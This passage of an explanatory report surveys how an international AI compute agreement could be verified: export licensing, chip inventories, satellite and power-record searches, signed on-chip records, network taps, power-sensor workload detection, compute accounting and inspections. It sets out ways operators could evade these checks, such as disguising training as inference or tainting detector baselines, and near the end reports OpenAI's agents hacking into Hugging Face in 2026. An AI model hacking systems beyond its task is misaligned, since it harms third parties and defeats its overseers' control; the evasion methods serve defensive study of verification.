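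The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any overseas data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides on each application individually. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

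The rule treats anything above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) as significant, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 16,000 TPP, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the same figure from TechCrunch. The threshold applies to the total across linked data centres, so splitting a large order between two connected buildings doesn't avoid it.

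At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A company could therefore stay within the American limit and still break theirs. BIS wrote its rule to restrain rivals of the United States, which can be done while allowing much more computing than a near-total halt would.

The rule relies on businesses to check their customers. Exporters should keep records of how a data centre checks who owns and controls the companies it serves. If the data centre won't provide this information, the exporter may be at legal risk. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, interprets the rule as presuming that the exporter then knows of a forbidden use. The duties also continue after delivery. If the data centre later starts to serve a restricted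 company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the chips already there.

BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for transactions that involve only approved parties, according to Holland & Knight. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Comparing the two figures could help show whether imported chips are being used where they were declared. If a company imported 10,000 H100s but its data centre never drew more than 2 megawatts, most of the chips would have to be idle or somewhere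 else.

It is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority to control remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service was outside its export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also asked Congress for a law to extend its powers, which suggests that it thought it needed one. But according to National Law Review, BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited supplying such services to Chinese companies.

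An international agreement could borrow the customer checks, the monthly reports and the rule on linked sites. But these controls apply to American technology that goes abroad. They give the US government information about data centres in countries such as Malaysia, but they don't tell the Chinese government about data centres in the United States, so they could not replace a registry that covered both sides.

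### Chips already sold

Even a perfect registry of new chips would leave out the millions that companies bought before it began. Most of these would presumably be declared when states joined the agreement, and inspectors would have to look for the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can reach unmonitored sites, this search has to succeed only once.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has built a partial inventory of AI chips using only public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million, or about 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

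Epoch AI knows much less about where the chips are than about who owns them. It found candidates for its catalogue of large data centres in public sources and confirmed them with building permits, company documents and satellite images. The catalogued sites house about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. The project looked only for large sites, so a government with intelligence agencies and legal powers could surely do better. At least 12.7 million or so chips have a known owner but are not in any catalogued site. Inspectors could start by asking those owners where the chips are and comparing their answers with sales records.

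That leaves the chips whose owners are unknown or don't answer honestly. Documents and informants are less likely to reveal small sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention. Inspectors would then have to search for the buildings directly.

### Satellites and power records

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outside, where a satellite can see it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously, of which the chips alone account for about 7. Such a site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside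 a small building is suspicious.

Smaller sites don't need such unusual equipment. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten on power and cooling, with the 100,000-chip row scaled up from their figures. The last two columns show how long a site running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap of Scher and colleagues and the 10^27 FLOP cap in two of the other proposals.

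| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Visible cooling | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large plant | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | Nearly 800 years |

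Whether satellites are good enough depends on the compute limit. If it is 10^27 FLOP, a site too small for satellites to find would need many years to exceed it, so inspectors can largely ignore single small sites. If it is 10^24 FLOP, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month while looking like a hotel in satellite images. Each time the parties lowered the limit, inspectors would have to look for smaller sites.

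The claim that satellites can detect data centres above 10 megawatts rests on rather little evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten base it on a single classifier, a program by Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. But only four were below 10 megawatts, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster. Four misses are too few to show where detection stops working, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites. The information about cooling equipment makes it plausible that detection gets worse somewhere below 10 megawatts, but the exact figure could easily change.

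A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, analysts would have to rule out 10,000 buildings. They would need other evidence to choose which to investigate.

Electricity records could help find unreported data centres. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre tends to draw a high and nearly constant amount. Few customers draw 10 megawatts this steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which probably misses some Chinese and company-owned sites. They also list smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137. That list is manageable, but power use alone can't show which customers are running AI.

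A list of customers that draw 1 megawatt also includes hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. At 0.1 megawatts, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers, too many for power company records to be useful in a search. The power company also may not hand over its records if its government is the one cheating. Other states can always use satellites, which don't need anyone's permission. Aircraft and drones produce sharper pictures, but they need access to the airspace and still see only the outside of the building.

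Power records and satellite images are most useful together, since a site that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but they have to be close to it, so nobody can use them to search a whole country.

### How much could stay hidden

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment makes every method less reliable at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten say that they have not studied this in depth and that intelligence agencies may have abilities the public doesn't know about. They conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody concealed them. They can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

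They also use production figures to estimate an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, which could not be much larger than the number of missing chips. They expect that further research could find the owners of many of the 4.5 million untraced chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But this figure is a judgement about what further research would find, and it treats a chip with a known owner as accounted for. If a government helped one of its companies hide some of its chips, the hidden stock could be larger, and only comparing sales records with the chips actually on site would reveal the difference.

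A million AI chips in one place would need about 1,000 megawatts and would be extremely hard to hide. Spread over 100 sites, they would need about 10 megawatts at each, which is around the level where satellites become unreliable for finding data centres. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, partly because they expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centres work as one. They suggest that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run.

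Inspectors relying on current public evidence could not rule out a hidden stock of about a million chips, or single sites with up to 100,000 chips. If the whole stock matched a million H100s in computing power and could work together at 40 per cent of its top speed, it would reach even the looser limit of 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

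## Checking what a declared data centre computes

After inspectors find a cluster and count its chips, they still have to check that the operator's account of the work is true and that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers of checks. In the first, security features inside the chips could sign a record of the work. In the second, devices on the network cables could copy some of the data that passes between chips. In the third, sensors could measure power or other physical signals while inspectors re-run part of the declared work on computers they trust. Baker and colleagues want each layer to be sufficient on its own, so that anyone cheating has to defeat all three. They expect a determined government could currently get round any of them.

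### Shavit's scheme

Much of this work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) In his scheme, built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the training data, the program and a series of checkpoints, or intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later collect snapshots from a sample of chips and ask for the transcript of the training run that produced them. They then rerun the declared program on the declared data from one checkpoint and see whether it produces the next.

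The inspectors need to repeat only part of the run. Suppose the transcript divides the run into 10,000 stretches and 1 per cent of them are false. Re-running 300 random stretches takes 3 per cent of the original computing and has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false stretch. But a cheat could also join the records of two separate runs, so that only the stretch where they meet is false, and the same sample would miss that stretch 97 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors also check every stretch with tests that take little computing, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

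A developer may have invented a transcript even if every stretch of it can be reproduced. Later research has concentrated on this problem. Choi and others proposed in 2023 that developers should start from random weights and use the training data in a random order, and that this randomness should be checkable, so that a dishonest developer can't choose a sequence of data that leads to the desired weights. They also proposed testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was most recently trained on, as a model in training normally does.

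Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat could tamper with the program instead. A supposed training program might just copy finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors would have to check that the program has the structure of a training program, and nobody has a complete method for doing so. Random ordering also fails when a model generates its own training data as it learns, because the data doesn't exist in advance.

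Shavit's scheme relies on software inside the chip to save accurate snapshots. Baker and colleagues add layers that work even if inspectors distrust the chip, and they extend re-running to inference and ordinary scientific computing. They would also measure the cluster's total computing, which limits how much a cheat can use to forge transcripts.

### Why a repeated run gives different numbers

Two runs of the same program can produce slightly different weights even when nobody has cheated, so inspectors can't rely on comparing checkpoints digit by digit. The main reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU carries out thousands of additions at once, and their order can vary from run to run.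 Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow.

Other causes include the random numbers that programs often use, and rounding, which may differ between chips. In some models, the part that handles a question also depends on which other questions arrive at the same moment.

Baker and colleagues think engineers could eliminate all these differences for inference with fairly simple methods. The operator would record the starting values of the random number generators and keep questions in their original batches. The model would use whole numbers, which need no rounding when a computer adds them. Storing the necessary data would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model. Training on GPUs is harder to repeat exactly, because GPUs tend to run faster when the order of additions can vary. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models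 on fully deterministic equipment, but it used its own chips.

Where hardware makes results vary randomly, inspectors need a tolerance. If it is too tight, they will accuse honest operators, and if it is too loose, a cheat can hide changes. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the random variation from hardware was small compared with the signs of cheating. That is encouraging, but researchers have done only limited testing of these methods.

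Inspectors may also need the same kind of chip as the operator, and the chip's manufacturer could be helping the operator to cheat. Inspectors can partly address this by converting the program to run on their own hardware and comparing the results, though this brings back the differences in rounding.

### Records signed by the chip

The on-chip layer uses secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Since that software controls everything else the chip runs, it could also record the work. The operator submits a program and declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data are. The system software checks this declaration against the program and the data. The chip then signs a certificate with a private key, which might confirm that a particular model came from a particular program and dataset.

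A cheat could delete an incriminating certificate. To prevent this, the chip could count its certificates with a counter that can only go up, or inspectors could require the certificates to account for all of the chip's running time. Inspectors would also have to make sure that every chip in the cluster keeps records. Otherwise a chip that doesn't keep them could pass unrecorded work to one that does.

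Some of the technology needed for these checks exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a feature that can let two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used such technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Developers have also released a limited version of signed work records as open-source software.

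These features have had poor security so far. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security chip with a laptop in 2020. Intel also reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Two other problems are unsolved. First, an operator might disguise forbidden weights as ordinary data or output, so the system software would need to detect this. Second, the United States and China would have to trust each other's chips. Inspectors could take a sample chip apart layer by layer and scan it, but researchers still need a reliable way to check that the scanned layout matches the published design.

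*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that current H100s already contain counters that track FLOP. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter a chip's work. But software can access these counters, and Nvidia designed them to find faults rather than to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari would therefore use them only for domestic regulation, where the operator cooperates.

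### Copying the traffic between chips

Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly. A device called a network tap can copy some of this traffic, including the small programs (kernels) that each chip runs. Inspectors can compare the copies with what the declared work should have produced. Unlike a signed certificate, this check doesn't require inspectors to trust the AI chip.

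The best place for a tap would be beside the chip, where it would pick up almost everything. But the connections there carry terabytes per second, and some are proprietary or packaged together with the chip, so engineers would have to redesign them. Taps between servers are easier to install but pick up less. Even there, about 100 gigabytes can pass every second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap would have to keep random samples or process the data as it arrives.

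Storing a hash of data instead of the data itself saves space. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that hashes and timestamps all traffic into and out of a data centre. If inspectors later ask, the operator has to show that the declared work corresponds to the hashes. The design is only schematic, and other methods would have to check whether the declared work obeys the rules.

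The hardest problem with taps is interpreting the data they collect. According to Baker and colleagues, no one yet knows how to show from kernels and samples of traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. Inspectors might work out what traffic the program should produce, or try to reconstruct the program from the traffic. Neither method works if the operator encrypts the traffic and doesn't share the key.

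A more ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure that may destroy the chip if opened. The processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it exchanges data with. Passing all the AI chip's data through the secure processor would slow the chip down, but according to Ansari, nobody has published by how much.

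### What power sensors can detect

A chip's electrical current rises and falls with the work it does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did 25 other kinds of work. A program that learned from the recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training stands out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the weights.

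Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The most successful disguise mixed small updates to a limited set of weights into ordinary inference. A detector trained on the other three disguises caught this one only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheat would need more chips or more time for the same training.

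An earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari used chips' own readings. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, its method averaged 98 per cent accuracy across 20 families of disguise but detected only 43 per cent of cases in the hardest family. The operator's software supplies those readings and could be made to fake them, which is a strong argument for inspectors using their own sensor.

Both studies taught a program to recognise forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work (inference and idling) and flagged anything that looked different, so inspectors don't have to guess how somebody might disguise training. On a day of test recordings, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

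That false alarm rate might still be too high for a large cluster. If each of 10,000 sensors raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. But the rate is based on a single alarm, which is too little evidence for a reliable estimate. That alarm also occurred while the chip was idle, so a busy cluster might produce fewer.

Kimpson also shows how the method can fail. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the alarm may go off almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, but at least they know something is wrong. It is worse if the operator secretly trains a model during the reference recordings. In one test, adding 18 five-second recordings of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold hid training that shared the chip with inference. The system raised no alarm on permitted work and still recognised undisguised training,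 so a simple test of the alarm would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors therefore have to control what the chip runs during the reference recordings.

These experiments are much easier than the real task. Each of the current-sensor studies used a single H200 in a facility run by the engineering company Amodo. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector. Recognising training is most useful where the rules forbid all training on a chip, since a power recording can't show a run's size or starting weights.

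### Adding up the compute

Inspectors need compute accounting to enforce a cap. They estimate how much computing a cluster did, subtract the declared work they have confirmed by re-running samples, and examine what is left.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, each with a top speed of 989 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP), and they achieve 40 per cent of it. There are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so the cluster can supply

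10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the operator declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the inspectors confirm it, about 2 × 10^24 FLOP is unexplained, twice the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

The operator may be innocent. If breakdowns or slow software held the chips to an average of only 31 per cent of their top speed, the declared work would account for the whole month. The inspectors would have to distinguish 31 from 40 per cent utilisation to know whether the operator had room for two forbidden runs.

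Measurement error could also hide a forbidden run, even when the declared work appears to account for all the computation. If the inspectors' estimate of the total could be wrong by 10 per cent, the error could be about 10^24 FLOP a month, enough to hide one forbidden run every month. The table shows how large an error would hide one run in clusters of different sizes, assuming the same speed and utilisation.

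| H100s | Capacity in 30 days | Error that would hide a run of 10^24 FLOP | Error that would hide a run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | About 100 per cent | Beyond the cluster's capacity |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 per cent | Beyond the cluster's capacity |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 per cent | Beyond the cluster's capacity |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.1 per cent | About 100 per cent |

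The accuracy that inspectors need depends on the ratio of the cluster's capacity to the threshold. With a ratio of 10 to 1, the error has to stay well below 10 per cent, and with 1,000 to 1, well below 0.1 per cent. Checking the accounts every week wouldn't help much, because a cheat could spread the run over several weeks and hide part of it in each week's error.

Baker and colleagues offer three ways to do the accounting. The simplest is to count the hours that chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. But utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the equipment. If the inspectors assume 40 per cent but the operator reaches 50, the operator can finish a declared month's work in 24 days and use the other six for about two and a half forbidden runs. If the inspectors assume 50 per cent to be safe, an honest operator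 who reaches only 40 can account for just 24 of 30 days of chip activity.

Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. But the energy per operation varies with temperature, clock speed, the number format and how much data the chip moves. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results, so they perform more operations than the model requires. An operator could overstate the amount of repetition to hide secret work.

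Inspectors could also check that the power pattern in each chip-hour matches that of confirmed work, much as Kimpson's detector does. A cheat might try to fit the declared job into fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern, but nobody knows how feasible that is.

Checking a data centre's computation to within a small margin of error may require a sensor for every chip, which means millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues conclude that methods outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate substantial error, probably in the agreements' early years. The tolerable error shrinks as clusters grow and dangerous models need less compute. Checking a cluster of 100,000 chips against a cap of 10^24 FLOP already requires more precision than anybody has demonstrated.

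### Reporting and switching off

Certificates, taps and sensors report what a chip does and leave people to decide how to respond, but other mechanisms can stop the chip directly. One is offline licensing, in which a chip needs a signed licence to run at full speed and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each deducting from an allowance as the chip calculates. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

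A lock on a chip would be useful even in a hidden data centre, where nobody reads the reports, because the chip would soon become useless without new licences. But a lock has to be much harder to defeat than a reporting device. Inspectors can discover tampering with a reporting device on their next visit, if the device shows signs of it. No inspector will visit a hidden building, so a lock there has to withstand the tampering. Ansari considers visible evidence of tampering a more realistic standard for treaties than perfect protection, and this favours reporting devices over locks.

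The two kinds of mechanism also fail differently. A broken reporting device leaves a gap in the records, whereas lawful work stops if a licensing system breaks or somebody withholds licences for political reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the operator's own government issues the licences, using a few known chips whose messages the other side can monitor. The other side would see every licence but could not refuse one.

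Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast links within groups of 128 chips but only a very slow link out of each group. The slow link could carry questions and answers, but not the volume of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. They think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code, although inspectors would have to check that nobody adds cables. Restricting connections works less well if the cap on training compute is strict, since 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about seven and a half months.

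### How soon this could work

Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Distinguishing training from other work is already possible where operators cooperate. Ansari rates metering on the chip as "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and others that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work began now, enough chips would have them by roughly 2032 to 2034.

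External devices might be ready sooner, because engineers can attach them to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it. They expected most other approaches to need years of research. Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, consider data-centre rules unverifiable today. In their forecast for such rules, they assume five years of serious effort and deliberately pessimistic conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many small sites. They propose simple monitoring devices in data centres and one shared facility, trusted by both sides, to run the confidential checks.

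Baker and colleagues, writing for RAND, give no date. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect the technical layers to remain open to cheating until research makes substantial progress. The three groups therefore broadly agree that the technology is feasible but not ready. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be, because Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, as did Brundage, one of the RAND authors.

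The forecasts also depend on an effort that has barely started. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025. At the price they use, 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million. The lack of a finished system two years after the MIRI estimate is therefore weak evidence of how long a well-funded programme would take.

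Some groups are now building pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200s. It also describes a test site at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which should make the results more credible than a developer's own demonstration. Amodo gives no results from either project, and both Amodo and Lucid are promoting technology they develop.

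A government that wanted an agreement next year could not wait for this technology, but Scher and Thiergart think that giving inspectors access to data centres can often make up for its absence.

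## Inspectors, audits and evidence from staff

People can find out things that no sensor records. A power meter may show when a cluster was training a model, but an engineer can tell an inspector who ordered the job and whether the company has another cluster.

Baker and colleagues supplement their three technical layers with three layers of human evidence: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These layers also protect the devices, because anyone who wants to rig a chip needs accomplices. One of their interviewees, who has worked in hardware manufacturing, said that changing an existing chip's design requires several levels of approval and that many people in the company would normally know about it.

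### A routine inspection

No international body inspects AI data centres yet, so the visit described here is hypothetical. It combines the practice of the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, with proposals from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Suppose an operator declares that it has 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers, and that it spent the past month using them to answer customers' questions, apart from one approved training run.

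In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools the IAEA uses. One is the itemised list of nuclear material that each facility must submit. The AI version would list chips, servers, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. Inspectors would start by comparing a sample of serial numbers with this list and looking for signs of tampering.

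Inspectors would then put seals on the servers, as the IAEA does on containers of nuclear material. Each seal has its own number and shows whether anybody has opened it, so on the next visit the inspectors can check seals instead of counting chips. But servers need to be opened for repair more often than nuclear containers do. If 5 per cent of the chips needed replacing each year, technicians would break about ten seals a week, and every repair would need a log entry and a new seal. Cameras would help to show that the technician was replacing a broken chip.

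Inspectors could also interview staff, for example by asking several technicians separately whether anyone has moved servers out of the building and comparing their answers. Baker and colleagues would restrict the questions to a narrow range agreed in advance, to protect company secrets. They would also let staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, because an engineer may know exactly what a cluster did without knowing that the company declared something else.

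The inspectors also choose which records to examine, such as repair logs, electricity bills and the schedule of computing jobs, and they re-run parts of the declared work if the technical records allow it. Baker and colleagues also suggest less technical checks, in which auditors could examine whether the company's cash flows add up or whether the declared work makes sense for the company. For example, it would be suspicious if a big AI developer claimed to have spent $1 billion on simulating the weather.

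Finally, the inspectors report any discrepancies and the operator's explanations. The IAEA compares each state's nuclear declarations with inspection results and other information, such as news reports and tips from other states, and draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Krawec thinks this cross-checking is what makes the system work. But she rates the feasibility of the hardware inventory as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand one.

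Such a body would be hard to staff. The IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year. Monthly visits to the 335 to 1,325 data centres thought to draw at least 10 megawatts would require about 4,000 to 16,000 inspections a year. By comparison, the New START treaty on nuclear weapons allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

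### Access to undeclared sites

Routine inspections can miss activity that a state does not declare. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can accept on top of ordinary safeguards. It has been available since 1997 and is in force in more than 140 states.

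Under the protocol, states must declare more of their nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. An AI agreement could use the same rule to let inspectors enter the building next to a declared cluster. Baker and colleagues would also borrow the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design during construction, when a hidden room is much easier to spot.

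A challenge inspection goes further, because any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request one anywhere on another party's territory. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which must tell the accused state at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop an abusive request, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

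The accused state has no right to refuse an inspection. It can negotiate over what the team sees, and it may take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The team then reports to the council, which considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

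No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Other states had grave suspicions about Syria for years but preferred other kinds of investigation, so the lack of requests is weak evidence that the threat of a challenge inspection deters cheating. Governments may hesitate to reveal the intelligence behind an accusation, or fear that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state.

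The IAEA can ask for a special inspection without waiting for one government to accuse another. It did so in North Korea in February 1993, after finding discrepancies in the country's declaration. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council. Other governments learned a lot about North Korea from the refusal, but this didn't stop its nuclear programme, and the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

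For AI, deciding who may request an inspection would be awkward. If the United States accused China, or the reverse, the two-member executive council that Scher and colleagues propose would have no neutral member to judge whether the request was genuine or an excuse to look around a rival's best laboratory. A technical body that could order inspections on its own evidence would avoid this problem if both governments trusted its staff.

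### What a finished computation leaves behind

Nuclear and chemical inspectors can find physical traces of work that ended long ago. In 2003 the IAEA took samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges. Iran had delayed the sampling and renovated the building, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium.

An AI chip carries no such residue. After a training run, the operator can clear the chip's memory and give it other work, and no swab or scan will reveal what it computed earlier. The finished weights may be the best evidence, and they fit on portable drives. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, an operator could have 12 hours' notice and then another 108 hours before inspectors entered the site, or five days in all. Moving 10,000 chips in that time would be hard to hide, but the operator could delete the files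 in a small fraction of it. The convention lets inspectors check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars, so an employee could carry the weights out.

Challenge inspections would be most useful for finding undeclared chips. To check past computing, inspectors would have to rely on records that the operator can't alter or, if there are none, on witnesses.

### Auditing a safety test

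Some agreements would require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. An auditor would then have to establish that the developer tested the same model it released, that it ran the test as it claims, and that the auditor saw enough to judge.

To check that the model in use is the one that was tested, the auditor can compare a hash of the weights taken during the test with a hash of the weights on the company's servers. But developers often train a model a little more after testing, or compress it to make it cheaper to run, after which the hashes no longer match. Somebody has to decide which changes require a new test. Identical weights can also behave very differently if the company removes a safety filter or gives the model new tools, so the auditor has to record the whole set-up.

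Checking how the company ran the test is harder, because an honest result can be badly misleading. A model that can break into a certain type of computer system in 10 per cent of attempts will probably fail and look harmless if it is tested once, but it has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The auditor therefore needs the instructions, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the full transcripts, or has to run the test independently. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends reporting enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

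Outside evaluators' access to AI companies has improved over the past few years. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, once had to clarify that it had not "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its work on them consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report in 2025 on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, the company gave it internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

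An investigation in 2026 shows why auditors need time as well as documents. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so if they had left on schedule, they would have had to rely on incomplete records.

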